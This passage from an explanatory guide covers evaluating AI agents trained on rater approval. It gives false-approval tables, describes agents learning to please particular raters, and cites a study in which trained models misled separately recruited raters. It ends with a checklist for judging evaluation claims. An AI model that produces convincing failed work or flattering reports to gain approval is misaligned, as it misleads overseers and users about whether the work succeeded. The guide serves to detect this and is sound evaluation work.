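| Confirmed success | 50% | 58% | 54% |
| False approval rate | 41% | 50% | 65% |
| Overall approval | 65.5% | 73.2% | 78.5% |

A developer who looked only at approval would release the version from late in training, although the one from the middle works best. Even a strict limit on how much training can change the model gives little protection if the starting model already often produces convincing failures, because a small change can then make them much more common.

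Most of the experiments that support these two measures used a program or another model in place of human raters, so they do not show whether people become harder to mislead.

### Using different raters for the final evaluation

A reward model can learn the preferences of the people whose ratings trained it, such as a liking for long reports. If the same people then rate an agent trained with that model, they will say it has improved. New raters who don't share those preferences are less likely to see an improvement.

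Suppose the original raters approve 80% of a set of attempts, new raters working under the same conditions approve 72%, and 60% are confirmed to have succeeded. The 8-point difference between the groups suggests that the agent has learned to please the original raters in particular. The new raters' approval rate is still 12 points above the confirmed success rate, so replacing the raters has removed only part of the problem.

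The trained models misled the final raters, even though Wen and colleagues had recruited these raters separately from the people whose judgements trained the two reward models for passage questions.

The final evaluation should therefore use different conditions as well as different raters. For example, if the training raters watched a short video, the final raters could also inspect the files. Developers should avoid returning to the same final raters after every change and keeping the version those raters prefer, since that again selects for approval.

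### Judging someone else's evaluation

The most important question about a claim that "raters approved 85% of the agent's work" is how often the raters approved failed work from this version of the agent.

| What to ask for | What a missing answer means |
|---|---|
| The false and true approval rates, measured on this version of the agent, with the number of attempts behind each | The reader cannot convert approval into a success rate. Rates from an earlier version are not a safe substitute. |
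| Exactly what raters saw, including any evidence the agent did not write | The approval may reflect a persuasive report or a misleading view of the work. |
| The raters' relevant experience, and the time they spent compared with the length of the work | The raters may have had no realistic chance of finding the faults. |
| Whether developers used similar ratings to train the agent or choose between versions, and how many versions they tried | Some of the score may come from pleasing raters or from lucky selection. |
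| Whether the final raters also supplied training feedback | The agent may have learned those raters' particular preferences. |
| Whether raters saw an AI's verdict before giving their own | The human ratings may repeat the AI's mistakes and cannot count as an independent check on it. |
| What happened when people used the work, and how long afterwards anyone checked | The rating shows a first impression, and problems that appear later remain unmeasured. |
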